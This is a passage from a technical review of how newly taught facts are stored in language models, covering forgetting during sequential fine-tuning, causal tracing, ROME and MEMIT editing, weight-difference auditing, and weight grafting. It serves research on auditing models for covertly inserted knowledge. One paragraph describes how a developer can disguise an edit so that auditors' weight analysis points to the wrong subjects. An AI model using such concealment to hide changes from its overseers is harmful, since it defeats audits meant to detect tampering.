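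A model that no longer answers questions about Zorvathine may still find the original sentence more likely than the base model did. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of a standard statement of each fact through the whole sequence and calculated how much of the initial gain remained:

R = (log p_now − log p_base) / (log p_taught − log p_base)

Here p_base is the statement's probability in the original model, p_taught is its probability just after the model learned the fact, and p_now is its probability after all twenty facts. R is 1 if the whole gain remains and 0 if the statement is as unlikely as it was at the start. Counting each run separately, models trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact in 54 cases, and the median R in those cases was 0.69. Models trained on varied examples failed every question about only three facts, too few for a useful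 comparison.

Retaining 69% of a gain in log-probability can still mean a large loss of probability. Suppose a statement has ten tokens, and training raises their average log-probability from −3.0 to −0.5. Keeping 69% of that gain leaves the average at about −1.28. A typical token then has a probability of 28%, compared with 5% in the base model and 61% just after training. The whole statement is less than 1/2,000 as probable as it was just after training, though still far more probable than in the base model.

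Some of the gain is unrelated to the particular fact. Statements the models never learned also became more likely, perhaps because they resembled the training sentences. After O'Neill and colleagues corrected for this, the median fell to 57%. The measure also covers every word in the statement, including those that are easy to predict from the preceding words. A model could therefore keep much of the gain by retaining the sentence's wording, even if it lost the link between Zorvathine and melting.

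O'Neill and colleagues interpret the result as lost access to a fact that is still stored. Their attempts to recover forgotten facts give this little support. Rephrased questions with added hints produced a correct answer in none of the 54 cases, though they did for all three forgotten facts taught with varied examples. Retraining a model on one of those three used the entire training allowance, whereas a new fact took eight steps. One might expect a fact stored intact to return faster than a new one. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the model now answers the old fact's questions with newer facts, which must be displaced first, but retraining a single fact is not enough to settle this.

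Damage to general abilities also makes the forgetting harder to interpret. Teaching twenty facts through repeated statements reduced scores on tests of mathematics, multiple-choice questions and following instructions from about 80% to between 3% and 37%. A model this damaged may fail a question for many reasons besides losing the fact. Lighter training left the general score at 54%, yet the models still retained only 6% of earlier facts, so general damage is probably not the whole explanation. Training on varied examples did less harm, and after all twenty updates those models still answered 77% of questions about a fact correctly when it was in the prompt. This shows that they could still use the information when given it, but not that they could retrieve their own stored copy.

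An auditor can use the surviving likelihood, like a true-or-false question, only to test for a fact they already suspect the model learned. They could write the fact as a sentence and compare its probability in the base and fine-tuned models, using similar untaught sentences as a control. The comparison might detect a fact even if the model fails every question about it, but it does not show where in the weights the trace is. O'Neill and colleagues also tried to find the location by replacing activations and swapping blocks of layers, but the best attempt restored only 5.9 points of accuracy, short of the 10 points they had set in advance as a meaningful result.

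### Adapter or training data

Lack of space cannot explain the forgetting in these experiments, because a rank-16 adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model has more than 18 million parameters and each adapter had to store only one fact. Full fine-tuning did not prevent the forgetting either. O'Neill and colleagues extended the sequence to one hundred facts and tested both methods. Models trained on repeated statements ended with 8.6–11.7% retention, and models trained on varied examples ended with 33.0–37.7%. Each range includes both methods, so the choice of method changed retention by less than 5 points, while the choice of data changed it by at least 21. They chose a separate learning rate for each condition, so this is not a clean comparison of the two methods, but the results give no sign that adapters are the main cause of the forgetting.

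Adapters often preserve more of what a model already knew than full fine-tuning does. In the same hundred-fact experiment, training on repeated statements lowered general ability by 73.5 points with full fine-tuning and 34.2 with adapters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on a series of language tasks rather than on facts. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with adapters, although the adapters' final accuracy was 5 points lower. The advantage also depends on the training settings. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters trained at high learning rates could cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

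A model can lose older knowledge even when its fine-tuning data is varied. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using paraphrases of each. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with adapters.

Their own method reduced the loss to 11% while teaching the new facts at least as well. It replaces one feed-forward layer with a table of a million memory slots and, at each step, updates only the 500 slots that the model uses unusually often for the new fact compared with ordinary text. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the weight difference is sparse and an auditor would know which table to examine. The slots contain vectors rather than words, so finding the changed ones would not by itself reveal the fact.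 Standard language models have no such table, so this result doesn't imply that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a sparse trace.

The evidence that the training data causes the forgetting also has a weakness, because O'Neill and colleagues gave both kinds of data the same number of training steps but did not control the size of the resulting updates. Repeated statements might cause more forgetting because they change the model more, in which case varying the data is only one way to limit the change. In a further experiment that supports this possibility, a penalty on how far each update moved the model's predictions raised retention with repeated statements from 1% to 36%, although the models then learned each new fact less well. With varied data and no penalty, more than half of the earlier facts still became unusable after twenty updates, and neither adapter capacity nor the measured overlap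 explains that loss.

Some of the forgetting comes from teaching facts in sequence. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a single adapter on 100 or 200 facts together, models answered 62–72% of questions correctly afterward. In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on twenty facts in sequence reached 53% at best. A developer who teaches a model a whole subject in one training run would avoid much of this forgetting, with or without an adapter.

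## Editing a single fact: what locate-and-edit methods show about location

In fine-tuning, the training process determines which weights change. A researcher doing knowledge editing instead picks a place in the model, calculates what must change there to replace one fact, and edits those weights directly. Locate-and-edit methods choose the place with an experiment meant to find where the model stores the fact. These methods work well, and researchers have often taken their success as evidence that facts have definite locations. If they do, an auditor could check for a newly taught fact at a specific place in the model.

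### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced an experiment called causal tracing together with their editing method. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every internal state, one vector for each token at each layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise obscures which building the prompt is about, so the model usually answers wrongly. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that the researchers replace the state at one token and one layer with the copy from the clean run, then run the later layers. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, that state carried information that the prediction depends on.

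Two differences in the probability of the right answer summarize the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 90% in the clean run, 1% in the corrupted run and 30% after the researchers restore one state. The total effect is 89 percentage points, and restoring that state recovers 29 of them. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer gives a map of how much each state affects the prediction.

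Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more in the upper layers, at the last token of the prompt.

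They also restored clean states while holding the feed-forward outputs at the same token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. The answer therefore seems to depend on how the middle feed-forward layers process the subject's name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early feed-forward site and late attention site in four models, including some that fill in masked tokens, unlike older models that predict one token after another.

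From these maps, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that when the model reaches the last token of a subject's name, feed-forward layers in the middle of the network receive a vector that identifies the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the needed information to the end of the prompt. Under this locality assumption, facts are stored in the middle feed-forward layers, and the model looks them up at one particular token. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of these layers could hold any fact equally well, though they still used the average trace to choose which layer to edit.

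### Writing a fact into one matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a lookup table. The widened vector that enters W is the key, k, and the output v = Wk is the value, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The key for "Space Needle" should produce a value that, among other things, raises the logit of "Seattle". Keys and values are directions in vector space, so a single matrix can hold many pairs, with some interference between them.

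To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs its key. It runs the model on the name after 50 short random openings and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token. It then uses gradient descent to search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model goes on treating the subject as a tower. The search changes no weights. The last step is a direct calculation:

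W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

This works because multiplying W_new by k* cancels the denominator and gives exactly v*. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Its inverse turns the update away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily, so other facts change as little as possible. Given C, the row vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ in this rank-one term depends only on the subject, while the column vector Λ depends on the gap between the new value and the old one.

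The division occasionally produces an update of the wrong size. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit to GPT-2 XL, meant to place China in Antarctica, in which the size of the update was off by three orders of magnitude. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fifty-fold. Earlier work had linked such collapses to single-token subjects at the start of the prompt.

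Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from their CounterFact dataset. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases with the original prompt and 96.4% with a reworded prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer on the same statement also reached 100% on the original prompt, but the score for similar subjects fell to 40.4%. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answer about the Space Needle does not change which landmark it gives for Seattle.

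Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and carried over to new wordings best around layer 18, close to the site the researchers had found by tracing. This agreement was the main experimental support for the locality assumption.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, spreads each fact over a range of feed-forward layers. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at layer 8, at the subject's last token. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the gap. MEMIT recalculates the gap after editing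 each layer, because each edit changes the input to the layers above.

Within a layer, MEMIT adds all the facts in one calculation. If the columns of K are the subjects' keys, and the columns of R are the amounts by which their values must change, the update is

ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where C again describes ordinary keys. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time for reworded prompts. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left it at 21.0%. The rank of ΔW can be as high as the number of facts. GPT-J's matrices have 4,096 rows, so an edit this large need not be low-rank at all.

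### Tracing does not predict where edits work

The agreement between tracing and editing was an agreement between averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it holds for individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew and used ROME to replace each one at nine different layers, one layer at a time. Their score for an edit was the share of the possible rise in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

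(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

For the same fact and layer, they also restored the feed-forward outputs in a window of five layers, at the most effective token, and measured how much of the true answer's lost probability came back. If edits work by replacing what a layer holds, they should succeed best where this recovery, the tracing effect, is largest.

Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

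| Used to predict edit success | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both together | 0.948 |

The choice of layer almost entirely predicts whether an edit will succeed. Adding the tracing effect for the particular fact improves the prediction by a tenth of a percentage point. Many facts had their largest tracing effect at layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME and MEMIT can change them by editing layers 4–9.

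The finding does not depend on ROME alone. ROME may have left little to predict, since its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, and the layer's large R² probably comes mostly from failures there. Hase and colleagues tried five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods, two of which were fine-tuning restricted to one layer or to five. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing and editing matched best in an artificial task that, like tracing, added noise to the subject's name, and even there the improvement was only about 3 points.

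Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, because a strong enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten earlier or later layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. Hase and colleagues point out that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which is a difficulty for their hypothesis because it suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues, however, had cited work that found little damage from exchanging layers.

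Tracing is still useful on this account because it drew attention to the feed-forward layers and to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a model's internal states carry information about a fact during a prediction, rather than which weights to change to alter that prediction. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and they caution that results may differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

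Tracing the same fact can point to different layers when the prompt is reworded. In case studies with GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" to layer 16 for a prompt saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the middle of a city, but to layer 12 or layer 20 when they reworded the sentence. They traced "Seattle" to layer 18 with one description of the Space Needle and to layer 14 with another. These are only a few examples, chosen to demonstrate a software tool, but if a fact were stored in one fixed place, rewording the prompt should not change the layer it is traced to.

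Another of their cases fits the idea that an edit overrides the old fact rather than replacing it. Multiplying the residual stream at any depth by the model's final matrix ranks the possible next tokens at that depth. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", no token related to South Africa entered the unedited model's top ten until layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact where it was stored, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one.

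### Whether a successful edit is evidence of location

Hase and colleagues compared editing with tracing. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit supports any claim about location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads (the units within each attention layer). Earlier work had used classifiers to pick the 16 heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a calculated vector to the output of those heads made the model more truthful.

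Editing 16 random heads worked about as well as editing the chosen ones when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, using a rank-1 adapter confined to those heads. Both did about as well as an edit that could use any head. Their earlier kind of edit had worked much worse at the random heads, often with no noticeable effect. They suspected that its recipe favoured the chosen heads, since the recipe and the choice of heads came from the same activation data. They then tried 24 heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of them was enough for the full effect, and none of the five had stood out in the original classifier test.

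Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit shows that an intervention at that location can change the model's behaviour, but is little or no evidence that the model stores something there. Showing storage would require evidence that the location is unique, or at least necessary. Their experiment removes successful editing as an argument that individual facts have locations. It does not prove that facts lack them, because it edited attention and tested truthfulness, which is a broad tendency. ROME's high scores show that a middle feed-forward layer can carry a fact, but the fact may have been stored elsewhere before the edit. Weight grafting, which swaps fine-tuned matrices in and out of the base model, comes closer to testing necessity.

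### Reading an edit from the weight difference

Whatever edits say about where old facts live, the edits themselves are easy to find for anyone who has the base model. After a single ROME edit, subtracting the weights gives zero for every matrix but one, and that one has rank one. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, showed that the subject of the edit can then be read from the formula. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of C⁻¹k*, so multiplying by C gives

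ΔW C = Λk*ᵀ

and every row of the result points along the subject's key. An auditor can run the base model on a list of candidate subjects and see whose key lies in that direction. For a batch of facts, the rows lie in the space spanned by all the subjects' keys, and the rank of the difference generally equals the number of facts.

The method recovered 93–100% of the subjects from batches of 10 to 100 edits in three models. To find what the edit said about a subject, Sun, Luo and colleagues tried candidate prompts and looked for the one on which the edited model was far more certain than the base model. For MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the right prompt came first 35–57% of the time and was in the top twenty at least 94% of the time. On a dataset of questions with more complicated wording, it came first 4–40% of the time. The approach assumes that the auditor knows which editing method the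 developer used and has lists containing the right subjects and prompts. The matrix C is easier to obtain, since 100 samples of ordinary text were enough to estimate it.

A developer who wants to hide an edit can alter the update formula. Sun, Luo and colleagues mixed the keys of unrelated subjects into the update while preserving its effect on the real ones, so the trace left in the weights pointed towards the wrong names. For a batch of 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, this moved the true subjects' average rank among the candidates from 51, about the best possible for a batch of that size, to 394. The model still gave the new answers 96% of the time.

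### Reading and reversing an edit without the base model

An auditor without the base model cannot subtract anything. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, worked under this restriction, with only the edited matrix and the rest of the model. Their method for undoing edits relies on singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

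M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The matrix sends each input direction v to a matching output direction u and stretches it by a factor σ, the singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. A matrix can be split in many ways, and requiring right angles picks out this one. That requirement is a mathematical convenience, so a piece need not correspond to a fact.

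A small example shows how SVD can expose an edit. Adding nine times the outer product of (0.6, 0.8) with itself to the 2 by 2 identity matrix gives a matrix with rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76). The edit isn't apparent from these entries, but SVD gives a singular value of 10 for the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 1 for the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Deleting the larger component removes the edit, along with whatever the original matrix did along (0.6, 0.8). Someone with the base model could avoid that loss.

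Youssef and colleagues did the same to matrices edited with ROME, removing up to 15 of the top pieces. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the one it had given before the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the top piece was nearly identical to the edit (a similarity of 0.98 out of 1), and deleting it alone restored 87% of the answers. In Llama 3, the similarity was 0.20, and deleting one piece restored only 5%. The edit was spread over several of the top pieces, so reversing it required deleting more of them.

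They also trained a decoder to name the object of an edit, such as "Paris" in the Space Needle example. They inserted each edited matrix at its original position in the model, fed in the same five meaningless tokens every time, and trained the layer's other weights until the model output the edited object. After training on 600 edited matrices, they tested the decoder on new ones.

| Model | Edited object named correctly | Original answer restored | Edited answer still given | Top pieces removed |
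|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% | 11 |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% | 13 |

The number of pieces is the one that worked best for each model. In every model, removing the edit was easier than recovering the original answer, which would be expected if the deleted pieces also contained some original weights. The decoder still scored from 87% to nearly 100% on kinds of relation absent from its training data.

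The object is only one of the three parts of a subject–relation–object fact. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the relation from the edited matrix. With 30 possible relations, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. They did not recover the subject, so an auditor might learn that someone had edited a birthplace to Germany without learning whose it was. Both the decoder and the classifier were trained on many examples of the same editing method, so an auditor would also need to know, or guess, how the developer had made the change.

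How often the decoder can name the new object from the finished matrix depends on the editing method and the model. It succeeded for 91% of MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 but only 66% of those to Mistral 7B. AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT, confines its update to input directions that ordinary text hardly uses, and the decoder named the object in 2–3% of its edits. Youssef and colleagues think this restriction keeps the new object from standing out in the matrix. Reversing an AlphaEdit edit required deleting 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3. Yet Sun, Luo and colleagues identified the subjects of AlphaEdit edits about as reliably as those of MEMIT edits, because they had the base weights and could examine the difference.

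### One mask for many edits

SVD looks for a strong direction separately in each edited matrix. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the edited matrix, and multiplied the two entry by entry:

W_masked = W_edited ⊙ K

Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask for each model and editing method, using 3,000 facts from ten relations, and tested it on edits to other facts from the same relations. A zero in the mask deletes a weight rather than restoring its value from the base model. Training rewarded masks that deleted few weights, made the model prefer the original answer again, and otherwise kept its behavior close to the base model's.

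| Method and model | Weights deleted from the edited layer | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% |

Holmov and colleagues counted an edit as reversed if the original answer became more probable than the new one. This test is easier to pass than the one Youssef and colleagues used. When Holmov and colleagues also checked whether the model's top prediction matched the base model's, the figures ranged from 60% to 78%.

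The mask's training data included none of the tested facts, so the mask cannot have supplied their old answers. Holmov and colleagues infer that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact without erasing it. The inference is sound but limited, and the result is unsurprising because a ROME edit makes a rank-one change to one matrix and leaves in place any contribution other layers made to the old answer.

Holmov and colleagues' explanation of how the suppression works is more speculative. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was 35 times as large as its normal contribution to the old one. Attention in later layers responded strongly to this signal, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed the surge in attention. They conclude that edits work by capturing attention, and that this is why an edited model often fails to adjust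 related facts. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's signal was only modestly larger than normal, though a similar surge appeared in attention at layers 19–21.

They also ran ROME with the mask already in place. Its success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which they take as proof that edits need the masked weights. The drop shows that those weights matter a great deal, but they cannot be strictly necessary, since more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. The mask reveals less to an auditor than the decoder does, because it marks weights that these methods use for almost any fact. It is also the same for every edit, so it cannot show which fact a particular edit inserted.

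### Compact because the method made it so

ROME edits leave compact, readable traces because of how the method works, so they are not evidence that facts in general, including those learned in fine-tuning, leave such traces. A ROME edit occupies one matrix because the researcher chose one matrix, and it has rank one because the formula only produces rank-one changes. The subject can be identified from the edit's row because the formula builds that row from the subject's key. The object is easy to decode because the search for v* pushes the object's probability as high as it can, which makes it unusually prominent in the weights. Changing the formula, as AlphaEdit does, can make the object almost unreadable to the same decoder while the edit still works.

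Gradient training has none of these restrictions. A training step on a single token also adds rank-one terms, but it generally adds them to every trainable matrix, at every token position that affects the prediction. Thousands of steps on varied texts then add many such terms together. The terms for one fact need not point in the same direction, stay in the middle layers or remain separate from those for other facts. If many layers can carry a fact, as Hase and colleagues suggest, training could use any or all of them. In Altaf's full fine-tuning runs, the weaker directions together held most of the update's energy, whereas in a ROME edit a single direction holds all of it.

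## Moving fine-tuned weights into the base model to find where new facts are retrieved

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and comparing the weights before and after does not show which changes matter for a new fact. Dynamic weight grafting, which Nief and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, tests this by swapping fine-tuned weights into the base model at chosen tokens. In experiments on film casts, models retrieved new facts mainly at the tokens of the subject's name and at the last token before the answer.

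### Why swap weights instead of activations

Causal tracing and similar methods replace a vector in the residual stream, which contains everything the earlier layers have added. Suppose researchers copy the last token's vector at layer 20 from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and the base model then outputs the new fact. Layer 20 may have retrieved the fact, but layer 5 may also have retrieved it, or attention at layer 12 may have copied it from the subject's name. Copying from the base model into the fine-tuned one is just as ambiguous. Replacing the vector at an early layer can remove information that attention needs to decide what to copy, and replacing it at a late layer can remove what attention has already copied.

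Swapping in a component's fine-tuned weights changes what it adds to the residual stream without directly changing the input it receives. The first swapped matrix receives the same input x as in the base model, so its output changes by exactly ΔW x. Inputs to later matrices change only because of the other swaps the researchers chose to make.

The rule for each component c and token position t is

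θ_c(t) = θ_c^ft if γ_c(t) = 1, and θ_c^base if γ_c(t) = 0

where θ_c stands for the component's weights and γ is a grid of ones and zeros that the researchers fill in. Earlier grafting methods used one set of weights for the whole prompt. Letting γ depend on t makes it possible to use the fine-tuned weights for one word and the base weights for the next.

In one example, the training texts are about an invented film, *Difficult Pair*, starring Tom Cruise and Josh Hartnett. The test prompt is "Tom Cruise starred in a movie with", and the correct next token is "Josh". To graft only the subject's name, Nief and colleagues run "Tom Cruise" through the fine-tuned weights and save the resulting keys and values, the vectors that determine how much later tokens attend to the name and what information they copy from it. They then switch back to the base weights for "starred in a movie with". If the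 model predicts "Josh", the fine-tuned weights must have added information about the co-star while processing the name, which the researchers call enrichment, and the base model must have been able to read that information.

Grafting only the last token means using base weights for every token before "with" and fine-tuned weights for "with" alone. The keys and values saved from the earlier tokens then contain nothing from fine-tuning. If "Josh" still appears, it must have come through the recall route, in which the fine-tuned weights retrieve it at the last token from the base model's ordinary representation of Tom Cruise.

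### The film experiments

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-2 XL, Gemma 1.1 2B and Pythia 2.8B. They built three datasets of 1,000 film records each. One paired invented films with real actors, another paired invented films with invented actors, and the third shuffled the casts of real films so that the training contradicted what the models might already know. They turned each dataset into just under 10,000 training texts using five article-style templates and five short ones (two question-and-answer templates and three plain statements).

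Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's five most probable next tokens. They chose this measure because a model may reasonably continue with "the" or a film title, and because a name can begin with different tokens, such as "Rob" and "Robert". The test is lenient enough that Gemma passed in one case where it gave "a" a probability of 36.5% and the right name, "Robert", only 1.6%.

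For the *Difficult Pair* prompt, the main comparisons would look like this:

| Tokens processed with fine-tuned weights | Result across the film dataset |
|---|---|
| "Tom Cruise" and "with" | Nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned model, in all four models |
| "with" only | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| "Tom Cruise" only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except "with" | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
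| Everything except "Tom Cruise" | Better than "with" alone, except in Gemma |
| "starred in a movie" only | Near zero in all four models |

The percentages come from the first version of *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025), in which the fully fine-tuned Gemma scored 100%. That version has no error bars or significance tests. This matters little for the contrast between the top and bottom rows, which is large, but smaller differences between models are less certain.

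The top row shows that the two places together are nearly sufficient, and the bottom row shows that the model needs at least one of them. The evidence that either can work alone is weaker. Recall alone succeeded for only about half of Gemma's facts, even under the lenient scoring. In five randomly chosen examples of Gemma using only recall, the right name was in the top five four times but came first only once. In three of the four models, accuracy was close to zero without fine-tuned weights at the last token, no matter how many earlier tokens had them.

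The middle rows also complicate the account of two separate places. In Llama, GPT-2 XL and Pythia, using fine-tuned weights at both "starred in a movie" and the last token worked better than using them at the last token alone, although using them only at "starred in a movie" achieved almost nothing. Nief and colleagues suggest that tokens between the name and the end of the prompt can also extract information from an enriched name and pass it on, but they did not investigate this further.

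The last token might matter only because the prompt ends in "with", which is part of the phrase that expresses the relation. To test this, Nief and colleagues also asked, "Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt?", followed by the start of an answer, "An actor named". The last token mattered again, so recall seems to depend on the position from which the model must answer. The pattern was similar for real actors, invented actors and shuffled casts, so overwriting an old association apparently used the same routes as adding a new one.

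A failed graft is harder to interpret than a successful one. Grafted models sometimes put most of their probability on common words such as "the", perhaps because the two sets of weights no longer work well together. The fine-tuned weights at a position might therefore hold useful information that does not show up in the grafted model's output.

### Separating the fact from the task

Fine-tuning on thousands of film texts teaches a model both who starred in each film and the general task, including predicting an actor's name after "starred in a movie with". A graft at the last token might work partly by supplying that general skill. To separate the skill from the fact, Nief and colleagues needed two models trained on the same task with the same names, only one of which had learned the fact being tested.

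They used a known weakness of language models to make such a pair. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Their training data described invented celebrities in sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model that learns this sentence usually can't name Barrington when asked who directed the film. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that Berglund and colleagues paired the names and descriptions at random to avoid overlap with what the models had learned in pretraining.

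An auditor who asks about a fact in the reverse of the order used in training can therefore miss that the model has learned it. This limitation comes from the usual way of training and can be reduced. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, keeping chosen strings such as names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

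Nief and colleagues trained a "task model" on texts in which one actor always came first, as in "Tom Cruise stars with Josh Hartnett", and a "relation model" on texts with both orders. Both models learned the names and the format, but only the relation model learned to answer "Tom" when given the prompt "Josh Hartnett starred in a movie with". If moving a component from the relation model into the task model produces "Tom", that component must carry something specific to the fact in this direction.

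The test at the last token treated the parts of the attention layer separately. The layer's query, key and value matrices determine which earlier tokens to read and what to take from them. The output matrix, O, converts the result into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. In Gemma and Llama, moving only O and the feed-forward layers worked almost as well as moving the complete attention and feed-forward layers. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the network. Moving the feed-forward layers without O reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

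Nief and colleagues infer that fine-tuning changes O so that its output triggers the right retrieval in the late feed-forward layers. The other attention matrices seem to learn the task, since the task model's versions worked just as well. To check this, they modified the base model to use, at the last token, O and the feed-forward layers from the relation model and the other attention matrices from the task model. This hybrid worked well only if the subject's name was also processed with the task model's attention. Recall therefore needs some earlier processing at the name, but this processing can be general rather than specific to the film.

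The result agrees in part with the earlier freezing experiment on Qwen 2.5, in which the model learned most new facts through its feed-forward weights alone. That experiment also suggests that changes to O are not essential. Grafting shows which changes a model uses after ordinary training, and these may differ from the changes it would need if some weights were frozen.

This finer localization covers only the recall route in Gemma and Llama. Recall was too weak in GPT-2 XL and Pythia for the same analysis, and Nief and colleagues did not break down the enrichment route by component. They contrast their findings with earlier work in which disabling attention did more damage than disabling feed-forward layers. The two results are compatible because disabling attention stops information from moving between tokens, whether or not attention learned the new fact.

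### Wikipedia articles and differences between models

Repeated templates might make retrieval unusually simple, so Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five machine-written rephrasings of each. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else did no better than the base model. Each route alone was weaker than it had been with the templates. Nief and colleagues reported results for the top 50 tokens as well as the top five.

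The effect may be smaller because the sample had only twenty articles, because the order of the names varied, or because some information about the films was already in Gemma's original training data. The format may also matter. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of fine-tuning on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that questions and answers taught more generalizable knowledge than articles did. The template datasets contained both formats, so part of the difference may come from how well the models learned the facts rather than how they retrieved them.

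Gentler training produced a similar change. When Nief and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth and mixed in ordinary web text and film reviews, the individual routes weakened, though the overall pattern remained. Retrieval through a single route may therefore result partly from intensive training on repetitive text.

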